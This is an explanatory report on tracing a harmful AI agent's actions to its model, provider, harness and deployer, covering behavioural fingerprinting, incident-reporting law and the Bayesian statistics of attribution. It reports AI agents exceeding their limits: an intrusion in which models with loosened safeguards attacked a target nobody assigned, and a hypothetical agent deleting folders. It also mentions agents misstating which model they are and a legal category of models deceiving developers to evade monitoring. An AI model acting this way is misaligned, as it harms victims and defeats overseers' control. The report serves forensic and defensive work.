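# Identifying the model and provider behind an AI agent's actions

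## What there is to identify: model, provider, harness and deployer

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses the next step and other software carries it out. Agents browse websites, send messages, write code and run commands on remote machines. When an agent does harm, investigators may need to know which model chose the steps and which company ran that model. Researchers call this attribution, or fingerprinting when it relies on patterns in the model's own behavior.

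The older field of cyberattack attribution is concerned with who is behind an intrusion. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) instead ask what is carrying it out, meaning the model and the software wrapped around it. An investigator can answer either question without answering the other, for example by identifying the exact model but not the person who used it.

### From a login back to a developer

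Suppose somebody logs in to a hospital's file server with a stolen password, copies a directory and disconnects. The commands arrive faster than a person could type them, so the hospital suspects an AI agent. The server log records the time, the username, the commands and the network address the connection came from.

The address leads to a machine, quite possibly one rented from a cloud company. That machine runs the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. The harness sent the model a long text containing the task, the available tools and the results of previous commands, and the model replied with a request to run a login command. The harness ran the command, opening the connection and supplying the password. It then added the result to the text and sent everything back to the model for the next decision.

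The model usually runs elsewhere, in the data centre of a provider, the organisation that runs a model and serves its outputs. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the default way to build a capable agent: the harness and tools run on machines that the agent's owner controls, while every call to the model goes to the provider, which records it against an account. The hospital's server then never exchanges traffic with the provider, so the address in its log doesn't identify the provider. The address leads directly to the provider only if the provider also runs the harness.

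The developer is the organisation that trained the model. It is often also the provider, as when Anthropic serves its own Claude models. The harness often has a separate maker. The account belongs to the deployer, the person or organisation that set the agent to work, who may have wanted the break-in or may have assigned a harmless task that led to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the duty of keeping agents traceable along the same lines. Model developers should supply verifiable information about the origin of a model and signal changes to it, agent builders should issue credentials that show who authorised an agent and for what, and deployers should keep those credentials up to date.

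### Where the links come apart

Current agent products can run several models from more than one company, so an investigator who identifies the model, provider, harness or deployer cannot necessarily infer the others.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a hosting company can serve one without its developer's involvement. The host then holds the record of each call. Chocron and colleagues give OpenRouter and Fireworks AI as examples of services through which deployers reach these models. A deployer with enough hardware can also run the model on its own machines, in which case no provider record exists. Chocron and colleagues' tracing method does not cover that case.

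Resellers add another company to the chain. OpenRouter sells access to many providers through one account, and its *provider routing* documentation explains how it chooses among them. For each request, it compares the providers' price, speed and reliability, then picks one at random, favoring the better ones. If the request fails, it tries another. Later requests in a conversation go to the same provider while that provider keeps a stored copy of the conversation, but this isn't guaranteed to last for a whole task. Customers can also specify a provider or list substitute models. The steps of a single break-in could therefore be spread over two or three companies, and the deployer might not know which. OpenRouter publishes its routing rules, but a dishonest reseller can swap in a different model under the advertised name.

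One agent can also use several models by design. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a setting where an Opus model makes the plan and a Sonnet model carries it out. It also says that safety classifiers check requests to the newest models. If they flag a request to Opus 5.5 as related to cybersecurity, Claude Code can re-run it on the older Opus 4.8, and the main session then continues on Opus 4.8. In the hospital's case, a model other than the one the deployer chose may therefore have written the commands in the server log.

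Deployers also combine products from different companies. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 together to compromise several Mexican government bodies. In a case like that, each company's records would cover only the calls to its own model.

Agents can hand work to other agents, which lengthens the chain at the deployer's end. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which agent A gives a task to agent B, and B uses a third party's add-on to fetch sensitive data from an outside service. The log shows B's request to the service, but not that A started the task or that B picked the add-on while it was running.

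### How exact an answer is

An investigator might identify a model more or less precisely, by naming the developer (Alibaba), a model family (Qwen3.5), an exact version (Qwen3.5-27B rather than the smaller Qwen3.5-9B) or a modified copy that somebody else has trained further. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) test whether coding services run the models they advertise. They add that one might also want to identify the deployed service and the routing of a single request, and they warn that evidence at one of these levels does not prove the others.

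Identifying a model's family does not identify the exact model or the product built on it. Habits that all Qwen models share cannot distinguish the 27B version from the 9B. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, nearly all of which relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so a family name does little to narrow the search among ordinary agents. The index covers general-purpose products on public sale at the end of 2025, which makes it a poor guide to what attackers choose.

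Knowing a model's version doesn't always settle which family and developer it belongs to, because one company can modify another's model. In March 2026 the software company Cursor released Composer 2, a model for programming. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, trained it further on a large body of mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) inside the same harness that customers use. The launch announcement did not mention Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), the company confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi, and a Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing.

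Composer 2 therefore has two developers. If it misbehaved because of something in Moonshot's training, other models built on Kimi K2.5 might share the fault, so it would be useful to identify Composer 2 as a Kimi derivative. If the fault came from Cursor's reinforcement learning, that identification would lead investigators to the wrong company.

A short model name in a log or configuration file can identify the model family without identifying the version. Claude Code accepts names such as "sonnet", and Anthropic's documentation lists which model each one stands for. "Sonnet" means Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's own service, Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud, and Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. These meanings change as Anthropic releases new models. Identifying the version therefore also requires knowing the provider, the date and any local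 settings that override the default.

Copies of a model with the same full version name can still differ. Providers often quantize open-weight models, which means storing their parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory. OpenRouter lists precisions from 4 to 32 bits per number and notes that quantized copies may do worse on some prompts, so the same model may behave slightly differently on two hosts.

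The name an agent gives itself is even weaker evidence. Pasquini and colleagues found that attacking agents often claim to be another model, typically an older and better-known one. Even a true name would not identify the deployer. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal liability, describes a hypothetical break-in by an agent that calls itself "Claude 6.1-Agent" in the logs. That name, if genuine, identifies a developer and a product, but it doesn't show that Anthropic ordered the intrusion, because any customer could have been giving the orders.

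### Who holds which evidence

The evidence that would settle these questions exists in most cases, but it lies with different parties.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Requests, commands and text that reach its own systems, with their timing | The agent's instructions, the model's messages, the provider's account records |
| Network operator | Addresses, and the size and timing of traffic | The content of encrypted connections |
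| Deployer | The full trace, the harness and its settings, the model name it asked for | What the provider or reseller actually ran |
| Provider | Prompts, outputs, times and the account behind each call | What happens outside its own service, except as the harness reports it back |

A trace is the ordered record of what an agent did: clicks, commands, requests and their timing. The deployer can keep a complete trace, but the victim has only the part that touched its own systems. How detailed that part is depends on the logging the victim set up beforehand. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) place a small script in web pages that records every click, scroll and keypress to the millisecond, far more than an ordinary server log contains.

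Chocron and colleagues use the term "observability gap" for the difference between what outsiders can see and what the provider can see. The victim knows that a login happened at 03:00 but can't link it to an account. The provider has the account, but it also has many other sessions from the same minute and no reason to look at this one. They note that the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, was traced to OpenAI only when the two companies connected their separate investigations.

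Deployers sometimes leak evidence of which model and harness they used. Pasquini and colleagues cite a campaign in which Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could name both the model (DeepSeek) and the harness (Hermes Agent) because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. Without such files, a victim has to infer both from what reached its own machines.

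### Recognising a model by its behaviour

Such inference works because models behave differently. A fingerprint is a pattern that a model or harness produces without anyone intending it, such as a preference for certain words or a tendency to re-run tests after every edit. A watermark is a statistical signal that somebody deliberately builds into a model's outputs or actions, and that anyone with the key or detector can find later. *AdaptPrint* (2026), a study of fingerprinting for hosted models, makes the same distinction between intrinsic characteristics and intentional embedding. A watermark can help the hospital only if somebody marked the model's output before the attack. Fingerprinting requires samples for comparison, but the developer doesn't have to do anything in advance.

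Collecting those samples is called enrolment. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran 14 models through the same browsing and shopping tasks in the same harness, labelled each recorded trace with the model's name, and trained a classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) to predict the name from the trace. When they changed the harness, a classifier trained on traces from the old one did little better than guessing, so they had enrolled each model only as it behaved in the original harness.

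The next choice is whether the classifier may answer "unknown". Closed-set identification assumes that the right model is among those enrolled, so a classifier with 14 enrolled models will return one of those 14 names even when the trace comes from a fifteenth. Open-set identification drops this assumption and allows the answer "unknown". Wang and colleagues use it to check advertised models, and their result can support the provider's claim, contradict it or be unknown. An unknown result means that the behaviour matched no enrolled model well enough, but it does not identify the model. The hospital has no list of the models an intruder might use, so open-set identification is the realistic choice there.

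Methods also differ in whether they need a live system. Active methods put questions or tasks to the model and study the response. A task chosen because different models handle it differently is a probe, and Wang and colleagues use small programming jobs that show, for instance, whether an agent checks its work after an edit or how it recovers from a temporary failure. Passive methods work on whatever the agent did while pursuing its own task. Pasquini and colleagues add the term "blind" for an observer who cannot read the model's output at all and sees only its effects, which is the hospital's position with its list of commands. (Some authors use "passive" differently. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) it describes methods that leave the original model unmodified, so a method that questions a live model can count as passive.)

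The distinction between active and passive identification is less clear when the defender prepares in advance. Pasquini and colleagues build decoy services that release credentials only after the visitor has written a change record, which gives the defender a page of the model's prose to study. They still class the method as passive because the defender never controls what the model reads as its instructions, but the decoy must be in place before the agent arrives.

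The hospital had no decoy, and the agent was gone by morning. Investigators can now use active methods only if they find a suspect service through other evidence and can query it. Even then, they would be testing the current service, which may have changed models since the night of the login.

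## When an investigation needs to know the model or the provider

Identifying the model behind the hospital's intruder could take weeks, and much of the response doesn't depend on it. Whichever model wrote the commands, the hospital will reset the stolen password, check its server and work out which records the intruder copied. Identifying the model is worth the effort only if someone would act differently as a result. This is usually someone outside the hospital, such as the model's developer, its provider, a regulator or another victim.

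### Faults that every copy shares

All copies of a model version start from the same parameters, so a fault left over from training is present in all of them, but a single deployer may never notice it. Suppose a model deletes a folder it should only have tidied about once in every 10,000 tasks. If the cases occur independently, a deployer who runs 2,000 tasks has an 82% chance of never seeing one. A deployer who does see one will probably blame a badly worded instruction.

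If 500 such deployers use the same model, together they run a million tasks and can expect 100 cases of the fault. About 90 of the deployers will see it at least once, but only about nine will see it more than once.

Even if everyone reports what they saw, no one can see the pattern unless the reports name the model. Suppose there are ten equally popular models, each with 500 deployers of this kind, and the other nine make the same mistake a tenth as often. A regulator would receive about 190 reports from ten million tasks, which would look like a rare mistake that agents in general make. Sorting the reports by model would show 100 for one model and about 10 for each of the others, so the regulator would know which developer to contact.

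The regulator would also need to know how many tasks each model ran, since a model with ten times the use would collect ten times the reports at the same fault rate. Providers are in the best position to supply that number. If nearly all 100 cases came from deployers with the same harness, the harness would be a more likely cause than the model. If only the newest version had the fault, and an older, sound version ran an equal number of tasks, sorting by model family would halve the apparent rate to one in 20,000.

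The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to add together related computer incidents that share a root cause. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 lack a working equivalent because incidents under both laws are assessed one at a time. The researchers designed a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, including a step that groups incidents with a common cause, and applied it to ten cases. Two cases, involving sexual deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users, qualified only after this grouping.

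That result is weaker than it sounds, because Gomez and colleagues also report that neither case reached the required severity in any single category of harm on their numerical scale. But their argument for grouping doesn't depend on those two scores. Grouping incidents by a shared technical cause requires a record of what they had in common, and if the cause is a fault left by training, that record must identify the model.

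### Where a dangerous capability came from

If the hospital's intruder had found a previously unknown flaw in the file server's software, investigators would want to know how an attacker got a model capable of that, because the answer determines who can do something about it.

| Source of the capability | Who can act | Useful responses | What they cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model that a customer misused | The provider | Close the account, search its other sessions, strengthen safeguards for all customers | The customer may return under another name |
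| An open-weight model | Hosting companies, and the developer for future releases | Close hosted accounts, reconsider the next release, help defenders prepare | People keep the copies they have downloaded |
| Stolen weights (a closed model's parameters) | The developer and law enforcement | Close the leak, search for the machines running the copy, warn likely targets | The thief needs no account |
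| A model trained on another model's outputs | The new model's developer, and the provider of the original | Fix or restrict the new model, block accounts that collect outputs in bulk | The new model keeps what it has learned |
| An unreleased model in internal testing | The developer | Stop the test, repair the barriers around it, reconsider the release | Damage outside the test has already happened |

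The first two rows can involve the same model. If an attacker used Kimi K2.5 through a hosting company, that company could close the attacker's account. If the attacker ran it on private hardware, there would be no account to close, and the practical response would be to fix the flaw in the server software before others exploited it. Investigators who had identified Kimi but not the provider wouldn't know which situation they were in.

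To a victim, an attack that uses stolen weights can look like ordinary use of a closed model, but it wouldn't leave calls in the records of the companies that serve the model. If the behaviour clearly matched a closed model and none of those companies could find calls that fitted the attack, theft would be a serious possibility. The match could also be mistaken, or the search of the records incomplete, and investigators should rule out both before accusing anyone of losing a model.

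Developers can also train a new model on text produced by a stronger one, which is called distillation. The new model may pick up some of the stronger model's habits, so a behavioural match could lead investigators to the wrong developer. Closing accounts at the stronger model's provider might stop further copying, but it wouldn't change the model that carried out the attack.

Outsiders have no samples of an unreleased model to compare against. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI attributed the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face to a combination of its models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one still in internal testing. Hugging Face could not have collected reference samples from the second model beforehand. There was also no outside customer to suspend, because OpenAI was running the test itself.

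### Stopping an agent and warning other victims

While an agent is still running, investigators usually need the provider's name more urgently than the model's. A hosted agent needs a reply from the provider before each new step, so the provider can stop it by refusing its calls. The provider first has to find the right account, and the time of the attack and a sample of the commands may help more with that than a model name.

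Refusing the agent's model calls won't stop a command that is already running. The harness may also be set up to try another company when one fails, an option the reseller OpenRouter gives its customers. In that case the reseller has to close the account as well. If the deployer runs an open-weight model on rented machines, the company to contact is the one renting them out.

A victim can often protect its own systems without knowing which model or provider was behind an intrusion. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* describes an intrusion of about four days, with two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and a day of intense activity. Hugging Face detected and contained it before OpenAI made contact. But to learn whether the same agent had entered other organisations, investigators would need the deployer's trace or the provider's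 records, so they would have to know which company to ask.

Scams present a similar problem, with many victims who don't know of one another. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, propose identifying the model behind a scam chatbot so that investigators can trace it to the provider. They also study whether two chatbots use the same system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model. A shared prompt is often a better lead to other victims than a shared model, because unrelated scams may use the same popular model, but scams that use the same private instructions probably have the same operator or a common supplier.

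### An exact version for a patch, a company for a shutdown

A provider can close an account without knowing which model version the agent used. Closing the account is also safer than blocking one version, because a deployer blocked from one version could switch to another model on the same account.

Repairing a fault takes more precise information. The developer has to reproduce the fault, find out which versions have it, change something and check that the change worked. The folder-deleting model makes its error about once in 10,000 runs, so a developer repeating ordinary tasks would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing three candidate versions would take 90,000 runs. A developer who tested only the wrong version might see 30,000 clean runs and conclude that there was nothing to fix.

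A deployer's full trace can shorten this work, because the developer can replay the task that went wrong instead of waiting for the fault to turn up by chance. The trace needs to record the exact model version, not just a short name such as "sonnet".

Some repairs also depend on knowing the provider. Suppose an open-weight model deletes folders only when it is run by one hosting company, which uses a quantized copy. The developer could test the original model at full precision and find no fault. The hosting company would have to fix its copy, and withdrawing the model everywhere would take it away from customers whose copies worked properly.

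Investigators may also need to know which family of versions a model belongs to. If the fault comes from training data that several versions share, the developer should check the whole family. Deployers might reasonably suspend all of those versions at first and then restore each one that passes testing.

### When the model makes little difference

An agent may have permission to delete a customer database that it only needs to read. If it deletes the database, the deployer should remove that permission whichever model was responsible, because another model, or an employee using the same account, could make the same mistake.

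Investigators can test how much the model mattered by giving the same task and permissions to several models in a copy of the system. If most of them delete the database, the instructions or permissions are the main problem. If only one does, and does so repeatedly, investigators should also tell that model's developer. The deployer has something to fix in either case, because the excessive permission allowed the deletion.

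Leaked credentials are simpler because the password in the hospital example would have worked for a person, an ordinary script or any agent. The hospital has to cancel it, find out how it leaked and check what else it gives access to. Knowing the model might help explain other things, such as how the intruder moved through the server so quickly, but it wouldn't change any of those steps.

When a person orders an agent to commit a crime, investigators mostly need to find the person. The provider's account records may help, but the model's name alone won't. The model becomes relevant if it should have refused the orders. Its developer would then want to know which version complied and whether it would do the same for other customers.

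### What authorities can demand

The EU AI Act requires developers of what it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable general models, to report serious incidents. The Act calls these developers "providers", a term that covers companies that develop a model, or have it developed, and put it on the market, but not companies that only host someone else's model. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to give authorities "relevant information" about incidents and possible corrective measures. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025 for models released from that date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later.

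The phrase "relevant information" doesn't expressly include a version number. But companies that sign the Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published to help companies comply, agree to report "the model involved", and the Code's glossary defines "model" as the relevant version or versions, as the context requires. They must also describe the chain of events and the evidence of the model's involvement. Their final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident. The Code is voluntary, so companies can meet their duties under the Act in other ways.

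Attribution affects when a company has to report an incident. Under the European Commission's Code, a signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counting from when it becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion is enough to start the period, so the company can't wait for proof. The period never begins if nobody connects the incident to the company's model.

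When another company hosts an open-weight model, this part of the Act requires the developer, not the host, to report an incident, even though the host has the records and the developer may have none. The Code partly addresses this by having signatories tell users and companies that build on their models how to report incidents. It also requires the final report to include connected patterns, including data on near misses. This gives authorities some of the pooled information that Gomez and colleagues want, but only after a serious incident has prompted a report.

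Once authorities know which model was involved, they can examine the model itself as well as read reports. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, can demand access to a model, including its source code. A company that refuses faces fines. Investigators could use that access to repeat the task that caused harm.

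Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also act on the model itself. It may request measures to bring the developer into compliance, or to reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the developer offers in them. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission could use them to take a hosted model off the EU market, but a recall would have little effect on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded and were running privately.

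California's law covers fewer incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, a category that requires a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage
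- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The hospital's copied directory would not meet any of these definitions on the facts so far. A fault that caused $20 million of property damage in each of 100 separate incidents would not meet the law's damage threshold either. The total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to $1 billion.

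If an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to notify California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The statute requires the reporting system to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It doesn't expressly require the model's name or version, though a developer might well put them in the description.

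New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers the same four kinds of incident and requires the same four items in a report, so it doesn't expressly require a version either. Developers have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, starting when they determine that an incident has occurred or have enough facts to reasonably believe one has. The new office in charge may add reporting requirements, including for information gathered after an incident, so it could ask for the exact version without another law.

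Members of the public can also report incidents in both states, but they won't be able to look up whether others have had trouble with the same model. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records laws. California's summaries, which begin in 2027, will be anonymised, and Johnson (2025) notes that the public won't learn which models were involved. New York will publish anonymised totals from 2028. The agencies could still compare incidents by model internally if developers include the model names.

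### Does naming the model excuse the deployer?

Some critics worry that calling a model dangerous draws attention away from the people who put it to work. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the social scientist Hannes Cools objected that describing an AI agent as acting on its own deflected some criticism from OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he told The Korea Times. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and had asked them to pursue complex attacks.

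Leaving the model's name out of the investigation would hide useful facts, although Cools is right that the name can't settle who was responsible. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told the same newspaper that the system appeared to have carried out the hack by itself. People chose the test and its safeguards, and the models then found a route to a target that nobody had assigned. Investigators need to examine both the people's choices and the models' behavior, because better barriers around one test wouldn't show whether the same models would behave this way elsewhere.

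A good incident record would therefore include the model's version, along with the instructions, permissions and safeguards in place and who chose them. In the OpenAI case, that would draw attention to the company's decisions. It would also help a deployer respond to a developer that tried to shift the blame, since RAISE leaves large developers free to argue that another person or factor caused the harm. A deployer who had recorded only "an AI agent" would struggle to show that the same version had failed for other customers too.

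## How much a match proves: the statistics of attribution

An incident record that names a model is only as reliable as the evidence for that name. The hospital has little more than its server log, so its investigators might run the intruder's commands through a classifier trained on labelled traces. Suppose the classifier labels the commands "model A", and its makers report that it gives this label to 95% of the traces A produces. The hospital needs to know how often traces with that label come from A, and that share can differ from 95%.

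Statisticians call confusing these two probabilities the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, includes a standard warning against it for their reports. The gap between the two probabilities depends on how plausible A was before anyone ran the classifier, and on how often the classifier labels traces from other models "A".

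### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule combines these quantities. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10%, for example, means odds of 1 to 9.

> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if A produced the trace, divided by the probability of the same evidence if something else did. A ratio of 20 multiplies the odds that A produced the trace by 20, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

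*Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026) describes the top of this fraction as similarity and the bottom as typicality. Suppose 95% of A's traces show it re-running tests after an edit, so a trace with that habit looks very much like A's. If 90% of other models' traces show the same habit, the likelihood ratio is only 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, and the habit is almost worthless as evidence that A produced the trace.

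In a trial, the expert estimates only the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury supplies the starting odds from the rest of the case. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), another study of authorship, follows the same division. An incident team usually has to estimate both, and it should record its starting odds separately from the strength of the behavioural evidence so that a reader who thinks A was a less likely suspect can redo the calculation.

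### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A classifier can recognise 14 models. It identifies the right one for 95% of each model's traces and spreads its errors evenly over the other 13, so it picks each wrong model for 5% ÷ 13, or about 0.38%, of the traces. Before running the classifier, the investigators think there is a 10% chance that the trace came from model A, and they are sure that the right model is among the 14.

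If the classifier labels a trace "A", the likelihood ratio is 95% divided by 0.38%, or about 247 using the unrounded percentages. The odds that A produced the trace rise from 1:9 to 247:9, a probability of about 96%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 traces, A produces 1,000, and the classifier labels 950 of them "A". The other models produce 9,000, and it labels about 35 of those "A". So 950 of the roughly 985 "A" labels are correct.

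Now suppose the investigators still assign A a probability of 10%, but assign 30% to models the classifier wasn't trained on, which leaves 60% for the other 13 known models. The classifier has no "unknown" label, and it labels 30% of the unknown models' traces "A", perhaps because one of those models is a newer version of A. Out of 10,000 traces, it labels as "A" about 950 from A, 23 from the other known models and 900 from unknown ones. Of these 1,873 labels, 950 are correct, or about 51%.

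The classifier is as accurate on its 14 models as before, but the likelihood ratio has fallen from 247 to about 9 because the alternatives now include models that often look like A. The starting odds also matter, as the table shows for the same classifier.

| Chance of A before the verdict | Chance after, if all candidates are known | Chance after, if a third of the alternatives' share belongs to unknown models |
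|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 90% |
| 10% | 96% | 51% |
| 1% | 71% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 1% |

The answer in the second row is as low as 51% largely because the classifier assigned 30% of the unknown models' traces to A. If it had spread those traces evenly over its 14 names, about 7% would have gone to A, and the answer would have been 80%. Investigators therefore need some idea of how closely the missing models resemble A, which is hard to get without samples of them.

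A model that is easy to identify once a detector has been trained on it can still pass for another model before then. In the browsing experiments by Lugoloobi and colleagues, Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest of the 14 models to identify. But when they left it out of the training data, their detector was worse than chance at flagging it as unknown on three of the four sets of tasks.

A likelihood ratio compares only the explanations put into it, and all of them could be false. The 2015 guideline for expert reports from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) tells experts to choose the alternative that matters in the case, even if another would produce a larger ratio. For example, comparing model A with an unrelated model might give a high ratio, but if the dispute is between A and its previous version, the relevant ratio could be close to 1.

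### From a score to a likelihood ratio

The worked example took the error rates as given. A real classifier usually produces a score, and a score of 0.95 does not necessarily mean a probability of 95%. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, use weather forecasts to explain the difference. Forecasts of a 70% chance of rain are well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they cover, but overstate the chance if it rains on only 60%. Uncalibrated scores can still rank the candidates correctly. Wang and colleagues claim only that the scores in their tests of coding agents show how well each enrolled model fits relative to the others.

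To calibrate a method, researchers run it on cases with known answers and fit a formula that turns scores into likelihood ratios. The usual choice, logistic regression, fits a straight line:

> log of the likelihood ratio = α + β × score

The labelled cases determine α and β, so they should resemble the case under investigation. Barlow and colleagues note that this is hard for threatening letters, because comparable texts are rare or hard to obtain. The hospital would have similar trouble, because it would need traces of many known models copying files from a server, preferably in the intruder's harness, which it hasn't identified. A line fitted to shopping traces could give badly wrong ratios for a break-in.

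Researchers then check the calibrated ratios on further labelled cases. The standard measure, C<sub>llr</sub>, assigns each case a penalty. The penalty is log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 1/LR) when the named source is the true one and log<sub>2</sub>(1 + LR) when it is not, where LR is the likelihood ratio. The score is the average of the two groups' mean penalties. Lower scores are better, and a method that always gives a ratio of 1, which provides no information, scores exactly 1. A ratio of 1,000 adds a penalty of about 0.001 for the true source but about 10 for a wrong one, so a few confident mistakes can make a method's score much worse.

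Rare errors are hard to measure. A classifier that labels none of 300 traces from other models as "A" could still have a true error rate of 1%, which would lower the likelihood ratio in the worked example from 247 to 95. The Forensic Science Regulator advises experts with limited data to give only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred", and considers a ratio above 1,000 from a single observation unlikely without a large, relevant set of data.

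### Combining signals without counting them twice

Investigators can multiply the likelihood ratios of two signals when the signals are independent, meaning that, for any given model, knowing one wouldn't help predict the other. For example, the verdict with a ratio of about 9 left A at 51%. If the intruder also left a note whose wording is 20 times more probable from A than from the alternatives, the two signals together have a ratio of about 185, which raises the probability of A to 95%.

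Timing and harness often fail this condition. Suppose 80% of agents running model A use a certain harness, compared with 10% of agents running other models. Evidence of that harness then has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favor of model A. The harness always pauses for two seconds between actions, and no other harness does, so the pauses also have a ratio of 8. They add no information once the harness is known, so the combined ratio is still 8, which raises a 10% starting probability to 47%. Multiplying the two ratios would give 64 and wrongly raise it to 88%.

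The general rule is to multiply the first ratio by the ratio for the second signal *given the first*. In this example, the second ratio is 1. Real cases fall in between, because models also differ in how long they take to respond. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that timing contributed most to their classifier's decisions, but they didn't vary the type of graphics processor or the location of the servers, so some of the timing that seems characteristic of a model could come from the machines that ran it.

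Long traces bring the same risk. If 100 independent clicks each favoured A by a ratio of 1.1, the combined ratio would be almost 14,000. But clicks in one session aren't independent, because a model that has settled on a way of working tends to repeat it. Authorship researchers have the same problem with long or repetitive texts, which can make evidence look stronger than it is. Barlow and colleagues propose two corrections that adjust for length and repetition without a separate calibration step. Across 15 collections of text, the better one beat ordinary calibration in about 45% of tests. Wang and colleagues avoid one form of double-counting by treating the six runs in each test as a single sample.

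Ghatpande and colleagues show how to combine signals that overlap. They took two posts of about 1,000 characters from each of 2,287 Japanese bloggers and scored pairs of posts with seven systems. Five of these counted features such as function words and commas, and two used language models. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to labelled pairs to weight the seven systems jointly. The combination gave larger ratios when it was right and smaller ones when it was misleading, and the best version reached a C<sub>llr</sub> of 0.32. The same approach could work for agents, but the weights would depend on how the signals overlapped in the training data, so investigators would have to refit them if A's users moved to another harness.

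### Setting a threshold

A system that can return "unknown" needs a threshold, the minimum strength of match for naming a model. A higher threshold prevents some false attributions but misses more true ones. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, the system wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of samples from unknown models as coming from enrolled models, and correctly named the model for 71% to 76% of samples from enrolled models. A stricter setting reduced false acceptances to 2.5% but also reduced correct identifications to 59%. The tests included only four unknown models, so the error rate could be quite different for the models an investigator encounters.

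Where to put the threshold depends on what each mistake would cost. On average, naming A does less harm than holding back when

> odds on A > cost of a false attribution ÷ cost of a missed one

Suppose the hospital is deciding whether to ask a provider to search its records from the minutes when the break-in happened. If a pointless request and a missed lead would be about equally bad, the odds that the match is right only have to exceed 1 to 1, so the 51% verdict would be just enough. A mistaken request takes up some of the provider's staff time, but a search may produce evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier.

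A public accusation can drive away a company's customers and bring in regulators, and it may stop investigators from looking for the real source. If a false accusation would be 99 times as bad as wrongly staying silent, the odds that the accusation is correct must exceed 99 to 1 to justify making it. Starting from a 10% probability, reaching those odds requires a likelihood ratio above 891. Even the 96% verdict falls well short, since about one in 28 accusations made on evidence of that strength would be false.

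Forensic practice offers a rough parallel. The Forensic Science Regulator separates investigative opinions, which suggest possible explanations and help direct an inquiry, from evaluative opinions, which weigh the findings under competing explanations. An investigative opinion doesn't measure how strong the evidence is. Like an investigative opinion, a classifier's result could reasonably start an inquiry, but an accusation needs an evaluative opinion.

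Testing more traces also produces more false matches. A website that ran the example classifier on 100,000 visits, all by the other 13 models, would wrongly attribute about 385 of them to A.

### Why the best fit is not proof

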